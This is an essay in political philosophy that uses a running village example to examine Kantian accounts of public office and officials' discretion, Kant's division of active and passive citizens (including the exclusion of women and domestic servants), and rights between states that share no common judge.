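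Suppose a judge rules that the strip of grass by the marsh belongs to Ana. A retired lawyer had reached the same conclusion a week earlier, and for better reasons, but only the judge's ruling settles what Ben's daughter has to do. If the lawyer had driven her goats off the grass, he would have imposed his opinion on her, even though the court later agreed with him. If the judge had told friends over supper that the goats ought to go, that would have been an opinion too.

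The hardest cases to compare are an official's mistake within her mandate and her good deed outside it. Clara misreads the land register and taxes Ben's daughter for a field that belongs to her cousin. This is a faulty public act, and the valley owes the daughter a refund. Another year, Clara spends part of the road money on a widow's leaking roof. The roof is more urgent than the road, but Clara has no authority to decide that taxpayers should pay for it. She could have used her own money or asked the legislature for a hardship fund.

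On the Kantian view, Clara treated the taxpayers' money as if it were hers to give, though many readers will sympathize with her about the roof. Not every honest mistake by an official is a public act. If Clara sincerely believed that she could jail people who paid late, she still would not have the power to do it. An official can misapply a power she has, but she cannot acquire one by mistake. This distinction is sometimes hard to draw, for the same reason that Ana and Ben could not agree on where the field ended, and someone other than Clara must be able to draw it.

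### Whether legal authorization is enough

Ripstein's critics doubt that these conditions make Clara's act an act of the valley. In *The Power of Public Positions* (2018), Thomas Sinclair asks how mere institutions could solve the problem of the state of nature. People there depended on one another's private judgement, and officials are also people who use their own judgement. Sinclair thinks contemporary Kantians have not explained this convincingly, and he sketches an answer for them.

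As Garofalo reports the idea, officials do not claim authority as individuals. They get it through public procedures and exercise it as part of the state, in a role that anyone might have. Clara's assessment of the tax prevails over that of Ben's daughter, but Clara does not claim to be a superior person, and next year their positions could be reversed. Ripstein emphasizes the purposes for which officials use their powers, whereas Sinclair emphasizes the position itself. Garofalo thinks Sinclair sometimes tends towards the view that an official's reasons do not matter as long as she chooses an option the law permits.

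Chiara Cordelli requires more of officials than either of them. In *The Privatized State* (2020), she argues that a government which hands its work to private organizations falls back towards a state of nature. According to Dorfman and Harel, her account of representation also considers the representative's motives. If so, a company could collect the road tax under a clear statute, follow every rule and still not act in the valley's name, because it treats the decisions as business. Ripstein would ask whether the company kept to a public mandate. The disagreement is real but easy to overstate, since Cordelli need not require Clara to have become commissioner out of love for the valley. The reasons Clara uses when she decides matter more.

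*Kantian democracy and public administration* criticizes Cordelli's view for demanding too little of a democracy and leaving too much room for rule by people who are wiser than others about justice. It also suggests that anyone who worries about officials imposing their own will may have to abolish the bureaucratic state and involve ordinary citizens in administration. That would spread Clara's discretion among more people, which might be a good idea, but the citizens who chose the road company could also favor their own relatives.

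The legal scholars Dorfman and Harel argue in *Reclaiming the Public* (2024) that public purposes are not enough to make an institution public. They quote Ripstein's remark that a legislature's will is omnilateral if the distinction between public and private purposes applies to it in the right way. They reply that many charities pursue public purposes, and may even accept a strict duty of loyalty to the public, but nobody regards a charity as a public authority. This reply is not quite fair to Ripstein, who also requires a mandate. But others may draw up a mandate on people's behalf.

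*A Public Conception of Political Authority*, the first chapter of the book, therefore distinguishes acting "for us" from acting "in our name". A parent acts for a child, for example, and a lifeguard acts for a swimmer. The chapter illustrates the difference with the story in Exodus in which the Israelites promise to obey God's laws (before hearing them, on the traditional interpretation). Even if the laws were just, everyone consented, and each person had an equal say in the decision, Dorfman and Harel would consider the arrangement tyrannical, because the laws were made for the Israelites and not in their name.

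Dorfman and Harel hold that an official acts in the people's name only if her decisions reflect their perspective. Such decisions are attributable to the people, who must take some responsibility for them, though this does not mean that anyone may blame or prosecute them for what their government does. Reflecting a perspective can take interpretation. In one of the chapter's examples, Alan represents Daniel, who supports capital punishment only because he believes that it deters murder. If it does not deter murder, Alan may represent Daniel better by voting against it. On another view, which Dorfman and Harel also consider plausible, officials should defer to people's essential features, such as their culture or class, rather than their opinions.

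Nobody can represent a whole valley as closely as Alan represents Daniel. Dorfman and Harel accept a sufficient degree of representation and judge the system of government as a whole rather than each decision. They also count people's views about procedures. Ben's daughter may oppose the road tax but still think an elected legislature should decide such things. If so, the tax can be attributed to her.

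Dorfman and Harel's account departs from Kant's because it appeals to the worldview that people actually have, whereas Kant's test is whether a whole people could accept a law. Suppose nearly everyone in the valley regards the high pasture as sacred, and the deputies pass a law opening it to private owners on equal terms. The law passes Kant's test, but on Dorfman and Harel's account it would be hard to call it the valley's own.

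Their account gives Ben's daughter a better reason to see the law as hers. It also gives officials a dangerous argument, since Clara might claim to know the daughter's essential features better than the daughter does. Dorfman and Harel admit the risk of totalitarianism and reply that a false claim to represent people creates no authority. They add that elections can help make the claim true. But people will disagree about whether it is true, and if each of them may decide, they are relying on private judgement again.

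They also hold that a state has no political authority over a group whose values differ radically from everyone else's, though the group may still have duties to respect other people's rights. A Kantian must say more, because even if the herders' values set them apart, they share a marsh with the farmers, and someone must settle what each side owes the other.

### Discretion and private reasons

Suppose two companies bid to repair the road, and both meet every criterion in Clara's mandate. Garofalo uses a case like this to argue that Kantians have not explained how officials may choose when the law leaves several permissible options. He thinks everyone will agree that Clara may consider efficiency or fairness, but may not choose a company because it will give her brother a job. Yet none of these considerations is part of people's innate right to freedom.

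A Kantian could say that Clara's reasons do not matter as long as the company is qualified, but that would allow her to hire for her brother's sake. Garofalo adds a worse case, in which some American legislatures refused public money to religious schools out of hostility to Catholics. A state may decide not to fund such schools, but he thinks legislators cannot act on behalf of Catholics while treating them as second-class citizens.

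Or a Kantian could forbid acting on any reason that the mandate does not require, and then Clara would have to draw lots. Garofalo does not think a lottery would be wrong in itself, but a law that required one for every such decision would give the citizens' well-being no weight, and nobody can reason with a lottery.

Ripstein answers that officials must be able to give public grounds for what they do, by showing how it relates to maintaining a rightful condition. When he discusses roads, he allows officials to consider what people will find pleasant or convenient. Garofalo asks why the public's convenience counts and Clara's profit does not, if innate right is indifferent to both. He also wonders what to say about an official who wants to promote the citizens' salvation or improve their taste.

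He considers several ways out:

- Leaving the choice to a fair procedure does not help, because the procedure needs officials, and they need to know which reasons they may use in it.
- Dividing the burdens equally requires some measure of them, and Kantians have no common scale for weighing one person's salvation against another's birdwatching.
- John Rawls's idea of public reason allows only reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. But a Kantian counts people as reasonable if they accept equal freedom, which they can do while disagreeing about nearly everything else, so few further reasons would pass.

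Garofalo leaves Kantians to find a standard of their own. One could begin with the separation between the office and its holder. Making the road easier for carts is a reason for any commissioner, but employing Clara's brother is a reason only because Clara is the commissioner. She may not act on a reason that would disappear if somebody else took over the office. This test explains why she cannot favour her brother, but it does not rule out salvation as a reason, since her successor might be just as devout. It also does not rule out hatred of Catholics, and excluding that requires the further principle that officials may not act on the denial of anyone's equal standing.

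So the objection succeeds in part, because Kantians can say why some reasons are private but do not have a complete criterion. It doesn't follow that Clara's discretion is no better than Ana's private judgement. The legislature left this choice to the commissioner and can take it back, and a court can ask her to explain her decision. If Clara decides badly, Ben's daughter can complain that Clara misused a power, whereas Ben could complain only that Ana had no such power.

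### An outsider who decides better

A visiting engineer who knows far more about roads than Clara would have chosen the other company. If public offices exist because they produce good decisions, it is hard to see why the valley should prefer Clara's decision to the engineer's. Dorfman and Harel make this point against two common defences of public institutions, that they are more efficient than private ones and that they are more loyal to the general interest. A private institution might do better on either measure. History does not settle the matter either, since private companies have governed territories, and private people did most of the tax collecting before the later nineteenth century.

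On Ripstein's view, the engineer's opinion is good advice. The valley can follow it, and it can appoint her commissioner, after which her decisions will be public acts. But she may not replace Clara's choice with her own just because hers is better. The drawback is that a bad commissioner may leave a dangerous bridge open while everyone waits for the legislature to act. A Kantian need not condemn an engineer who blocks the bridge with a cart to save lives, but doing so would not entitle her to run the roads.

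Dorfman and Harel are stricter about judges. They think even the most just decision by a complete foreigner would be his private judgement, because he is not a member of the community that has to live with it. (They also think a state may not leave certain decisions to artificial intelligence.) Their requirement about perspectives does not seem to explain this, since a foreigner who had studied the valley for thirty years might understand its people better than a local judge. Membership looks like an additional condition. Ripstein's account does not obviously need it, provided that public law appoints the judge and defines his powers.

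### How much misuse an office can bear

If one of the two qualified companies bribes Clara and she gives it the contract, then on Ripstein's account she has used her office for a private purpose. The contract should still stand until a court cancels it, because if the losing company could ignore any decision it believed to be corrupt, people would be judging for themselves which official acts counted. But when Clara demands ten coins for herself, she is not making an official decision. There is nothing for a court to cancel, so Ben's daughter may refuse her as she would refuse anyone else.

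It is harder to say when the whole office has become private. Ripstein's remark about officials who work only for their pay does not settle this, because such officials may still do their job. Dorfman and Harel say that a government must be "sufficiently representative", and that how much is sufficient depends on the importance of the decision and the role of whoever makes it. They give no figure, and one would probably not help. If Clara sold one contract in ten but the losers could take her to court and win, she would be a corrupt official in a public office. If she sold fewer contracts because nobody dared to bid against her friends, the office would be in a worse state.

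A better measure is whether anyone can still hold Clara to the law. Ben's daughter needs to be able to find out what the rule is and appeal to someone outside Clara's control who can reverse the decision and have Clara dismissed. If instead the commissioner's job is openly for sale, the buyer sets the tax high enough to recover the price, and no court will hear complaints, then the office is the buyer's property, even if it is still called public. Paying a private collector would not by itself have this result if the law fixed the rate and the courts enforced it, though a collector who kept a share would have a reason to overcharge.

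Capture is harder to detect than corruption. A company's friends may persuade the deputies to write criteria that only that company can meet. Clara then follows her mandate honestly, but the mandate itself serves a private purpose, so comparing her conduct with the law will not reveal the problem. Someone has to ask whether the law has public grounds, and the company's friends will have prepared some. They may say that local experience matters, and they could be right. Kantians can explain what is wrong with such a law, but their theory does not make it much easier to recognize one.

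Corruption in one office does not make every other office private. If Clara sells her decisions, Ben's daughter still has to obey the court that ruled on the strip of grass. But corruption in the courts is more serious than corruption in the road office, because a working court can correct Clara, while she has no authority to correct a court. Once the judges sell their verdicts too, nobody with authority is left to distinguish Clara's official acts from her private ones. Clara's decision would then no longer give Ben's daughter a reason to pay for the road, though she might still have other good reasons to pay.

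## Who counts as a citizen

Ben's daughter can challenge Clara's tax bill in court, and at the next election she can vote against the deputies who appointed Clara. In Kant's state, somebody else would have to represent her in court, and she would have no vote. She owns her goats, sells her cheese and takes orders from nobody, but Kant counts all women as passive citizens (6:314).

### Active and passive citizens

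Kant gives a citizen three attributes (6:314). Lawful freedom means that he obeys only laws to which he has consented. Civil equality means that nobody among the people can bind him in ways he could not bind them in return. Civil independence means that he owes his existence and upkeep to his own rights and powers as a member of the commonwealth, not to another person's choice. Only people with civil independence are active citizens, who may vote. The others are passive citizens, whom the laws protect but who have no part in making them.

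Kant distinguishes civil independence (*Selbständigkeit*) from the independence that belongs to innate right (*Unabhängigkeit*). This is why Davies (2023), in *Kant on Civil Self-Sufficiency*, prefers to translate the civil kind as "self-sufficiency" rather than "independence". A servant has her innate right in full, so her master may not lock her in a room, but she lacks civil independence as long as she has to serve him in order to eat.

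Kant admits that the idea of a passive citizen seems to contradict the idea of a citizen, and he offers examples to remove the difficulty. Apprentices, minors, all women and a woodcutter hired to work in someone's yard are passive citizens. Other examples contrast people who do similar work, such as the barber and the wigmaker. That pair comes from *Theory and Practice* (8:295n), and the rest come from the Doctrine of Right (6:314–315).

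| Passive | Active |
|---|---|
| private tutor | schoolteacher |
| domestic servant | civil servant |
| blacksmith in India who works in his customers' houses | European blacksmith who sells finished goods to the public |
| tenant farmer | leasehold farmer |
| barber | wigmaker |

Davies argues that passive citizens have to put themselves under a private person's authority to live. A barber can practise his trade only on a customer who lets him, while a wigmaker can make a wig and sell it to someone else if the customer refuses to pay. Prussian schools received money from the state, so a schoolteacher did not depend on one family as a tutor did. Wealth does not explain the distinction, since Kant would count a tutor as passive even if several families wanted to hire him and he earned more than a schoolteacher. On Davies's reading, someone who cleans government offices is an active citizen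 and a professional basketball player is a passive one. Kant concedes that it is somewhat difficult to say what makes a person his own master (8:295n).

### Working one's way up

Kant says that dependence on another's will does not conflict with people's freedom and equality as human beings (6:315). Passive citizens therefore keep their innate right. They can also demand that the laws, whatever the voters decide, let anyone work his way up from the passive condition to the active one, as when an apprentice becomes a master craftsman or a tutor finds a post in a school. Kant did something like this himself, and Jacob Weinrib suggested in 2008 that Kant became a schoolteacher rather than a tutor because he valued civil independence.

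It is hard to see how women could work their way up to voting. In *Theory and Practice*, Kant lists not being a woman as a natural qualification for voting, alongside not being a child (8:295). Unlike an apprentice, who can finish his training, a woman can do nothing to acquire this qualification. Kant says in the same essay that birth is not an act of the person born and so cannot create any inequality in his legal position (8:293). By this standard, and by his objection to a hereditary ruling class, he should have rejected a law that kept half the people from voting because of their sex.

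Kant was exposed to other views. Pascoe notes in *Kant's Theory of Labour* that Kant's frequent dinner companion Theodor von Hippel, the mayor of Königsberg, argued publicly that women should have the vote.

### Laws that some people make for everyone

The exclusion of dependent people is a problem for Kant's larger argument. If a legislature acts in the name of everyone subject to its laws, it seems odd that servants, labourers and women should have no say in choosing it. *Kant's republican account of citizenship* names his notion of citizenship as one of the major challenges for readers who take his theory to be about freedom from domination.

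Kant could answer that an omnilateral will does not depend on counting votes, and he does accept laws made by a king. But a king's subjects are at least all in the same position. Where only independent men vote, some subjects make the law for others, and the voters include the masters of people who cannot vote. Suppose the valley's householders pass a law that lets employers dismiss servants at once but requires servants to give three months' notice. The householders can bind the servants by voting without being bound by them in return, which looks very much like the inequality that Kant's second attribute rules out.

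Kant defends denying servants the vote by saying that they may become householders. This defence has some force for a young apprentice, who might accept a few years without a vote if he could expect to have one later, but none for anyone who can never qualify. Even for the apprentice, it shows only that the law does not exclude him permanently and does not explain why he should wait.

Interpreters have tried to explain or repair the exclusion in several ways, which a modern case helps to compare. Ana is now old and has hired Marta, a foreigner, to look after her. Marta lives in Ana's house and works whatever hours Ana needs. Her residence permit is valid only while she works for Ana, so she has to leave the valley if Ana dismisses her. The valley lets foreigners vote after two years, and Marta has been there for three, so her nationality does not prevent her from voting.

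### Prejudice that the theory can drop

Davies thinks that Kant's account of citizenship does not require him to exclude women. Kant requires citizens to be male in *Theory and Practice*, but in the Doctrine of Right he lists women only as examples of dependent people. Davies infers that Kant excluded women by combining a general criterion, independence, with false beliefs about them. Kant thought that a husband commands and his wife obeys because of the man's natural superiority (6:279), and that women of any age are immature in civil matters (7:209). Without these beliefs, women who are under nobody's private authority would be active citizens like anyone else.

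This is a reasonable way to treat the later text, although Kant would probably have resisted it. He wrote "all women" and made no exception for widows who ran their own shops. His contemporary Johann Gottlieb Fichte thought an unmarried woman could manage her own affairs. Davies doubts that Kant agreed, because the *Anthropology* seems to put some man in charge of a woman's affairs even if she has no husband.

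The correction gives the vote to Ana, Clara and Ben's daughter, but not to Marta, who lives under Ana's direction and would do so even if she were a man. Marta is worse off in one respect, because Ana can now vote on the law about permits.

### A ballot that carries the master's choice

Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, the French revolutionary from whom Kant took the distinction between active and passive citizens, held that some people are too dependent to vote freely. If one person votes as another wishes, the other has in effect voted twice. Several interpreters, including Allen Rosen and Jennifer Uleman, attribute a similar worry to Kant, and Davies places Jacob Weinrib's 2008 paper in this group. Rosen emphasizes pressure from the master, whereas Uleman thinks Kant doubted whether dependent people could think independently. The worry had some basis in Kant's time, when people voted openly and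 servants often knew little about public affairs beyond what their masters told them.

Davies raises good objections to the idea that Kant was worried about pressure on voters or about their judgement. A travelling blacksmith has many customers, who may disagree about politics, so he could not vote as they all wanted. If pressure had been the worry, Kant could have recommended a secret ballot. As for judgement, Kant had been a live-in tutor and knew that a tutor could reason as well as a schoolmaster. If judgement had been the worry, we would expect him to distinguish people by it, but he distinguishes them by whose orders they live under.

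Kate Moran explains some of the examples more practically. Citizens who take part in lawmaking need time to gather information and debate, and a day labourer or a barber cannot easily leave his work to someone else. Davies replies that company owners and people who clean government offices may be just as busy, and that Kant would let them vote.

Davies thinks Kant was probably trying to prevent corruption. Kant says that a citizen must serve nobody but the commonwealth (8:295). Someone who also serves a private master might use a public power for the master's benefit, as Clara did when she hired a company for her brother's sake. This connects the exclusion with Kant's reason for having a state, because a law that served private people would not be public. But Kant never gives this explanation, and Davies does not think it justifies the exclusion. It supports a rule that a judge may not live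 on a private person's favour, but not taking the vote from servants, since the owner of a company is at least as likely as his employees to vote for the company's interests.

In Marta's case, a secret ballot would solve most of the problem. Ana could still keep her at home on election day or tell her how to vote, and Marta might obey for fear of losing her permit, but a law could give Marta the day off and punish Ana for threatening her. If voters have to be free of private interests, the permit law is a poor reason to exclude only Marta. She would gain from a permit that let her change employers, and Ana would no longer have a carer who cannot leave, so the requirement would stop both of them from voting on it or neither.

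### A duty to end dependence

Kant's remark about working one's way up can also support a demand on the state. According to Pascoe, in *Domestic Labor, Citizenship, and Exceptionalism*, Tamar Schapiro regards passive citizenship as a temporary departure from the norm of independence and the least unjust way to include dependent people in a state of independent ones. Helga Varden and Ernest Weinrib (not the Weinrib of the 2008 paper) conclude that the state must create the conditions in which passive citizens can become active.

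Kant gives this reading some further support by letting the state tax the wealthy to support the poor (6:326). Varden, in *Kant and Dependency Relations*, argues that the state's right to redistribute resources to the poor, children and people with impairments rests on Kant's account of dependency, not on charity. *Redistribution in the Kantian State* extends the argument beyond poverty relief to reducing economic inequality, but concedes that Kant sometimes seems to defend the relations of dependence that such measures are meant to reduce.

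The remark at 6:315 is too narrow to support this response. It forbids voters to pass laws that prevent anyone from working his way up, but it does not require the state to help him do it. Even so, it is enough to condemn Marta's permit. She could save money and set up as an independent nurse with several patients, but the law blocks her way up because she would have to leave the valley as soon as she stopped working for Ana.

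The permit is also objectionable for a reason that Kant did not discuss but that follows from his idea of a public office. Deciding who may live in the valley is a public power. By tying the permit to the job, the legislature has let Ana decide whether Marta stays for any reason Ana likes, such as a quarrel about cooking. Clara would have to answer to a court if she treated a taxpayer this way.

So the duty to end dependence, even in a modest form, does more for Marta than the other responses. But a permit of her own would not make her an active citizen by Kant's standard, because she would still make her living under a private employer's direction. Most working adults in a modern economy do the same, so they would be passive citizens too. Davies points out that a state could create more active citizens by nationalizing parts of the economy. If the valley employed Marta to wash the same old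 woman in the same house, Marta would gain the vote. It is hard to believe that her fitness to vote depends on who pays her.

This response also leaves the duty to end dependence with the wrong people. Until the state has ended it, only independent people can vote on how to do so, and some of them want to keep their servants. Dependent people, who most need the reform, would have no vote on it.

### Labour and the household

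Pascoe argues that the exclusion is more fundamental than any of these responses allow. In the Doctrine of Right, Kant recognizes rights over things, rights against persons, and a third kind, the right to a person akin to a right to a thing, which covers wives, children and servants. A day labourer agrees to do a particular job, but a domestic servant agrees to do whatever is permissible for the welfare of the household (6:360–361). If she runs away, the head of the household may fetch her back (6:283). He may not use her up, and he owes her food and protection, but Kant calls the household a society of unequals.

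Pascoe calls the position of such people "enclosed dependence". A factory worker can criticize his employer in print because his contract covers only his working hours and his purposes are otherwise his own. A servant has adopted the household's purposes as her own, and on Pascoe's reading she has no position outside the household from which to speak. Kant similarly says that passive citizens lack civil personality, and compares their existence to "inherence", as though they belonged to somebody else the way a colour belongs to a surface (6:314).

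The active citizen needs someone to cook his meals, wash his clothes and bring up his children. Pascoe's example is Kant's manservant, Lampe, whose work gave Kant time to be a scholar and a citizen. Household work thus supports the independence that qualifies the head of the household to vote, but disqualifies the people who do it. Pascoe also points out that if anyone can work his way up, that does not mean everyone can. A woman who escapes passive citizenship by leaving the kitchen to become a lawyer may hire another woman to take her place, which leaves the number of passive citizens unchanged.

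This describes Marta's situation better than the other readings do. Her duties have no clear limit, she lives where she works, and losing the job means losing her home and her right to stay. Pascoe says something similar about undocumented domestic workers today, whose employers can coerce them in much the way Kant's third kind of right allowed. Pascoe's account also explains why giving Marta a chance to rise is not enough. If Marta becomes a nurse with patients of her own, Ana will send for another worker, who will be in the same position.

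Pascoe goes further and holds that Kant's just state requires somebody to do this dependent work. Every society does need people to cook and to care for the old, but they need not live under a master or lose their vote for doing it. Pascoe herself suggests that everyone might share the work equally, or that the law might value and protect it like any other work. These reforms would greatly change Kant's account of the household, but they would not affect his argument that claims to land need public authorization, a judge and protection, since none of its steps involves servants.

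A Kantian can therefore give up civil independence as a qualification for voting. This is a larger change than correcting a false belief about women, because Kant presents independence as an attribute of citizens in general. It also removes the conflict between independence and his first two attributes, under which a citizen consents to the laws he obeys and can bind others as they bind him. Even before the valley makes this change, its land law binds Marta if Kant is right that people must obey an imperfect constitution. She could still complain that the legislature claims to act for her but has no good reason to deny her a vote.

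The vote alone would not be enough for Marta. She could help elect deputies who promised to change the permit law, but until they changed it, Ana could still send her out of the valley for speaking at one of their meetings.

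## Rights between states that have no common authority

The valley became a state of its own when it set up a legislature. Another state governs the hills above it, and an old treaty puts the border at the river. A flood cuts the river a new channel higher up the slope, leaving a meadow on the valley's side. Ben's daughter fences the meadow and registers it under the valley's land law. Tomas, a shepherd from the hills, has grazed sheep there all his life. He has no vote in the valley, and no court has authority over both states. He asks Ben's daughter why he should respect her fence, the same question her father once asked Ana.

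### States as neighbours without a judge

Kant thinks that states relate to one another as people do in a state of nature. In the Doctrine of Right, he says that neighbouring states are in a condition of war even when they are not fighting, because the stronger can always get its way (6:344). Like individuals who refuse to submit to a court, they do each other no wrong by fighting, but they have a duty to leave this condition.

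If Ana and Ben's daughter quarrel over a strip of grass, they can go to court, but states have no court above them, so a state that thinks another has injured it may pursue its right by war (6:346). In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant adds that neither side can count as being in the wrong, since that would require a judge's verdict (8:346). The result of the fighting settles the dispute without proving the winner right. The victor dictates terms because it has the power to. It may not charge the loser for the cost of the war, because it would then have to call the loser's war unjust (6:348).

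Kant says that, in a state of nature, a state may attack a neighbour merely because the neighbour has grown alarmingly powerful (6:346). Two years earlier he had rejected this policy on the ground that a state that announced it would only bring the danger on sooner (8:384). But he limits how states may fight, because the law of war has to leave them able to get out of the state of nature. They may not fight to punish, exterminate or subjugate one another, and they may not use assassins or poisoners or spread false news, since these methods would destroy the trust that a lasting peace needs (6:347).

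### Three defects in one border

Suppose a treaty makes a river the border between two states but doesn't specify whether the border moves when the river does. If the river shifts and a meadow ends up on the other side, surveyors from both states could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whose meadow it is. Goodwill would not help much either. Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), applies Kant's remark about well-disposed individuals (6:312) to states, which may also have prejudices they fail to notice. She uses the point against John Rawls, who thought that decent peoples would need no enforceable law between them because they would have no reason to go to war. Such peoples could still disagree about where their border lies.

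Even if the hill state is willing to withdraw its guards, it has no guarantee that the valley will respect the rest of the border in return. Kant thinks that a peace treaty signed with a secret reservation is only a truce, and that permanent armies keep other states in fear even if nobody intends to use them (8:343–345). States arm in response to one another until peace costs more than a short war would.

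The valley's land law also puts Tomas under a duty to keep off the meadow, though the deputies made it in the name of the valley's people and not in his. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Ripstein asks how conventions could bind outsiders, and the same question applies to borders. A legislature's will can therefore be omnilateral for its own people and unilateral for everyone else. Kant does not say this, but it seems to follow from his claim that only an omnilateral will can place everyone under a new obligation (6:263).

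The state gains no authority over the shepherds on the other side, however many people in the valley support the law. Kant requires citizens to consent, through their representatives, to every declaration of war, since a ruler may not use them up like potatoes he has grown (6:345–346). But that consent only allows the state to risk its own citizens' lives.

### Why a state may not force its neighbour under a common law

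Ana could force Ben into a civil condition, but Kant denies that the valley may do the same to the hill state. He says that states already have a lawful constitution within and so have "outgrown the coercion of others" who would bring them under a wider one according to their own ideas of right (8:355–356). Yet a few pages earlier, in his footnote on compelling a neighbour, he writes that all who can affect one another must belong to some civil constitution, and he includes states (8:349n).

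On Kleingeld's reading, when Ana forces Ben into court, neither has any public law to lose, so for Kant even a poor legal order is an improvement. But when the strongest states force others into a federation, they set its terms, and they may destroy republican institutions that a weaker people already has. Kleingeld argues that Kant's main objection is that compulsion violates the political autonomy of a people that has united under laws of its own. If his main objection were the danger to republican institutions, powerful republics could force despotic states to join whenever this made people freer, and Kant doesn't allow that either. Even people who want to be rid of their despot may not want to join a particular federation with a particular conception of justice.

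This explains well why the valley may not annex the hills. It is less clear that it forbids the valley to insist on a court that would rule only on border disputes and leave the hill state's schools, taxes and elections alone. The hill state's own courts cannot settle Tomas's quarrel with Ben's daughter, since they have no more authority over her than the valley's courts have over him. Kleingeld could reply that a people should decide for itself whether to accept any outside judge. But Ben also wanted to decide that for himself, and Kant held that Ana could force him to accept one. The difference must be that a people acts through a constitution while Ben acted only for himself, but it is hard to see why that should entitle a people to be judge in its own case.

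Kant's text does not quite settle this either. In the Doctrine of Right, he says that states exercise the right to go to war in order to bring about a condition closer to a lawful one (6:344). Read literally, this might allow the valley to fight for an arbitration treaty. The valley could also fight over the meadow itself if it believed the hill state had injured it. If the ban on compulsion also covered border courts, the valley could fight to take the meadow but not to have a judge decide who should get it. That would be a strange result for a theory that requires people to leave the state of nature.

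The best case for the ban is practical. Kleingeld quotes Thomas Carson's proposed correction to Kant, that the great powers should unite and compel the rest. She answers that the citizens of the compelled states would lose their political autonomy. A court imposed by the valley's army would have a similar fault, unless the valley submitted to the court on the same terms.

### A league, a congress or a state of states

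States have a duty to leave their lawless condition, even though they may not force each other to do so. Kant gave different accounts of what they should set up in its place.

| Date | What reason requires in the end | What states should set up |
|---|---|---|
| 1784 and 1793 | a union under public laws that it can enforce | the same |
| 1795 | a world republic | a growing league without power to enforce |
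| 1797 | a universal union, like the one that makes a people a state | a congress that its members may dissolve |

Wyrębska-Đermanović (2019), in *The World Republic, The State of States or The League of Nations*, attributes the long dispute among interpreters to Kant's vague wording. In the most contested passage, from 1795, Kant says that reason requires states to give up their lawless freedom and form a state of peoples, but since they do not want this, only the "negative surrogate" of a league can hold back war (8:357). Many readers think he lowered his demands because rulers would not meet them, the kind of reasoning he had attacked in *Theory and Practice*. Kant also says that a state of peoples would involve a contradiction, because many peoples in one state would be one people (8:354).

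Kleingeld answers both complaints. She argues that states should begin with a league and end up in a federation, so Kant has not given up the ideal. The contradiction arises because the law between states presupposes that there are several of them, not because the idea of a state of states is itself contradictory. Kant's warnings about a "soulless despotism" (8:367) concern a universal monarchy, in which one empire absorbs the rest. Kleingeld credits B. Sharon Byrd with noticing that commentators often mistake them for warnings against any world government, but thinks Byrd goes too far in treating the impression that Kant supports a league as misleading.

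Other scholars think Kant wanted nothing stronger than a league. Capps and Rivers (2011), in *Kant's Concept of International Law*, read him as describing a loose, noncoercive confederation of republics, and in *The Postulate of Public Right* they say that this is closer to the arrangements we now have than the global government others defend in his name. *International Right and Kant's World-Federation* presents a reading in which Kant rejects a world state absolutely and his system doesn't need one. *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant* finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of his theory, since we would expect republics to apply republican principles to their dealings with each other too.

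Kant's text of 1797 partly supports both a universal union of states and a looser, voluntary congress. Kant says that everything states can win or keep by war remains provisional until they form a universal union (6:350). But he also says that such a union would be too large to govern or to protect its members, so perpetual peace is an unachievable idea, though states have a duty to keep approaching it. He recommends a permanent congress that any neighbouring state may join and that its members can dissolve, unlike the United States of America (6:351). His model is the assembly of the States-General at The Hague in the first half of the eighteenth century, where most European courts brought their complaints. He admits that it didn't last, and that afterwards the law of nations survived only in books.

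Critics have long said that such a league achieves nothing. Kleingeld quotes Friedrich Gentz, who wrote in 1800 that states will honour a free treaty only until one of them has both the will and the power to break it. Kevin Dodson argues that the league cannot provide assurance, because no state can rely on the others' protection if each may excuse itself when it likes. Kleingeld replies that a congress gives states somewhere to take a dispute before they fight, and that we should judge it by the wars it prevents, delays or shortens as well as by its failures.

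That reply is a convincing defence of having a congress. Nine judges from distant countries would probably decide the meadow more fairly than either state, and both states might accept the ruling. But if the losing state may walk out, the ruling binds it only for as long as it stays, and the winner has no guarantee. By the standards Kant applied to Ana and Ben, this would not be a civil condition. Kleingeld's reading fits best with Kant's writings of 1795. In 1797 the final stage itself looks out of reach, and rights to territory may then stay provisional forever.

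### A dam upstream

Most of what states do to each other doesn't involve armies. Suppose the hill state's legislature hears objections, votes by a large majority to dam the river for electricity, and pays the farmers whose land the reservoir will cover. In August the river in the valley falls by half, and Ana's barley dries out.

Nobody in the hills has grounds to call the law unilateral. People in the valley may, because the hill state treats the water behind the dam as its own and expects them to accept this. The dam also made valley farmers poorer, but that alone does not make the law unilateral. Cheaper barley from the hills would make them poorer too, without putting anyone under a new duty. Almost every law has some effect abroad, so if such effects were enough, almost every law would count as an imposition on foreigners. Whether the hill state has taken anything from Ana depends on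 whether people downstream have a right to the flow, and neither legislature can settle that for both states.

A considerate hill state might release enough water for the valley's barley every August. The valley would be better off, but the hill state's engineers would still decide how much was enough, and a later government could decide otherwise. The valley has no better claim to decide alone. If its legislature declared that the whole river belonged to the people downstream, that would be just as unilateral. Requiring every neighbour's consent would work no better for rivers than for fields.

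On the most plausible Kantian position, the hill state's claim is like Ana's claim to her field. The state may build the dam and hold the water provisionally, provided it is ready to accept a common settlement. In practice this would mean publishing its plans, negotiating and letting somebody else judge the dispute. If it refuses any judge, its claim rests only on its physical power to hold the water. A treaty between the two states would help, but it would be a bilateral will, so it could not bind a third country at the mouth of the river. A commission of all three states could make rules for the whole river, though any of them might leave.

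The hill state's people voted for the dam and have a right to govern themselves. This is a good reason for the valley not to overrule them about electricity, but it doesn't show that they may also decide how much water is left for people who had no vote.

### Whether anyone inside a state owns anything conclusively

Ben's daughter still has her certificate for the meadow. If Ana lets a cow in, a valley court will order it out, so the right looks conclusive against Ana, but it is plainly not conclusive against Tomas.

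Kant himself says that even if an original contract solves the problem of first acquisition, what people acquire remains provisional unless the contract extends to the whole human race (6:266). At the end of the Doctrine of Right, he adds that a state of peace is the only condition in which laws secure what is mine and yours among people who live near one another (6:355). It would follow that nobody has ever owned anything conclusively, including Ana, even though her field lies miles from the border.

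A right's standing among fellow citizens is not independent of its standing towards everyone else. If arbitrators award the meadow to the hills, the valley had no authority to register it, and both the certificate and the court's order against Ana lose their force. Ana's own field is safer only because nobody disputes that it lies in the valley. Calling a right conclusive towards fellow citizens and provisional towards everyone else describes daily life better and explains what people gained by leaving the state of nature, but it overlooks this connection.

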